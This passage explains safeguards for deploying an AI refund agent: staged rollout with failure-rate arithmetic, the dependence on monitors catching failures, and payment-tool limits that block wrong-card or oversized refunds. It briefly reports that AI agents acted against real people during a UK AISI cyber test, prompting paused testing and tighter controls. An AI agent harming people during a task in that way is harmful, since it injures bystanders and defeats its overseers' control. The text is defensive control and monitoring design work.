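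A staged release reduces how many people a failure can affect while the company gathers evidence. Suppose the agent sends money to the wrong card once in 1,000 tasks. A full release would affect about 100 customers on the first day, while a release to 1% of traffic would affect about one. After three days at 1% without a failure, the company would have 3,000 failure-free tasks and could move to 10%. Three more days without a failure would add 30,000. This works only if the early traffic is a fair sample of the rest and the monitor detects failures. If the monitor catches only half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate is twice as high.

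Limits on an agent's permissions work even for failures that nobody foresaw. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people during one of its tests. The institute tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor runs in real time before resuming most of its testing.

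The refund agent's payment tool could be built to send money only to the card that paid for the order, never return more than the customer paid, and require a person's approval once the day's refunds reach a set total. The agent might still try to pay the wrong card once in 100,000 tasks, but the tool would block the payment. The company would then have to prove that the block works, and it could use ordinary software tests for this because the tool's code follows fixed rules.
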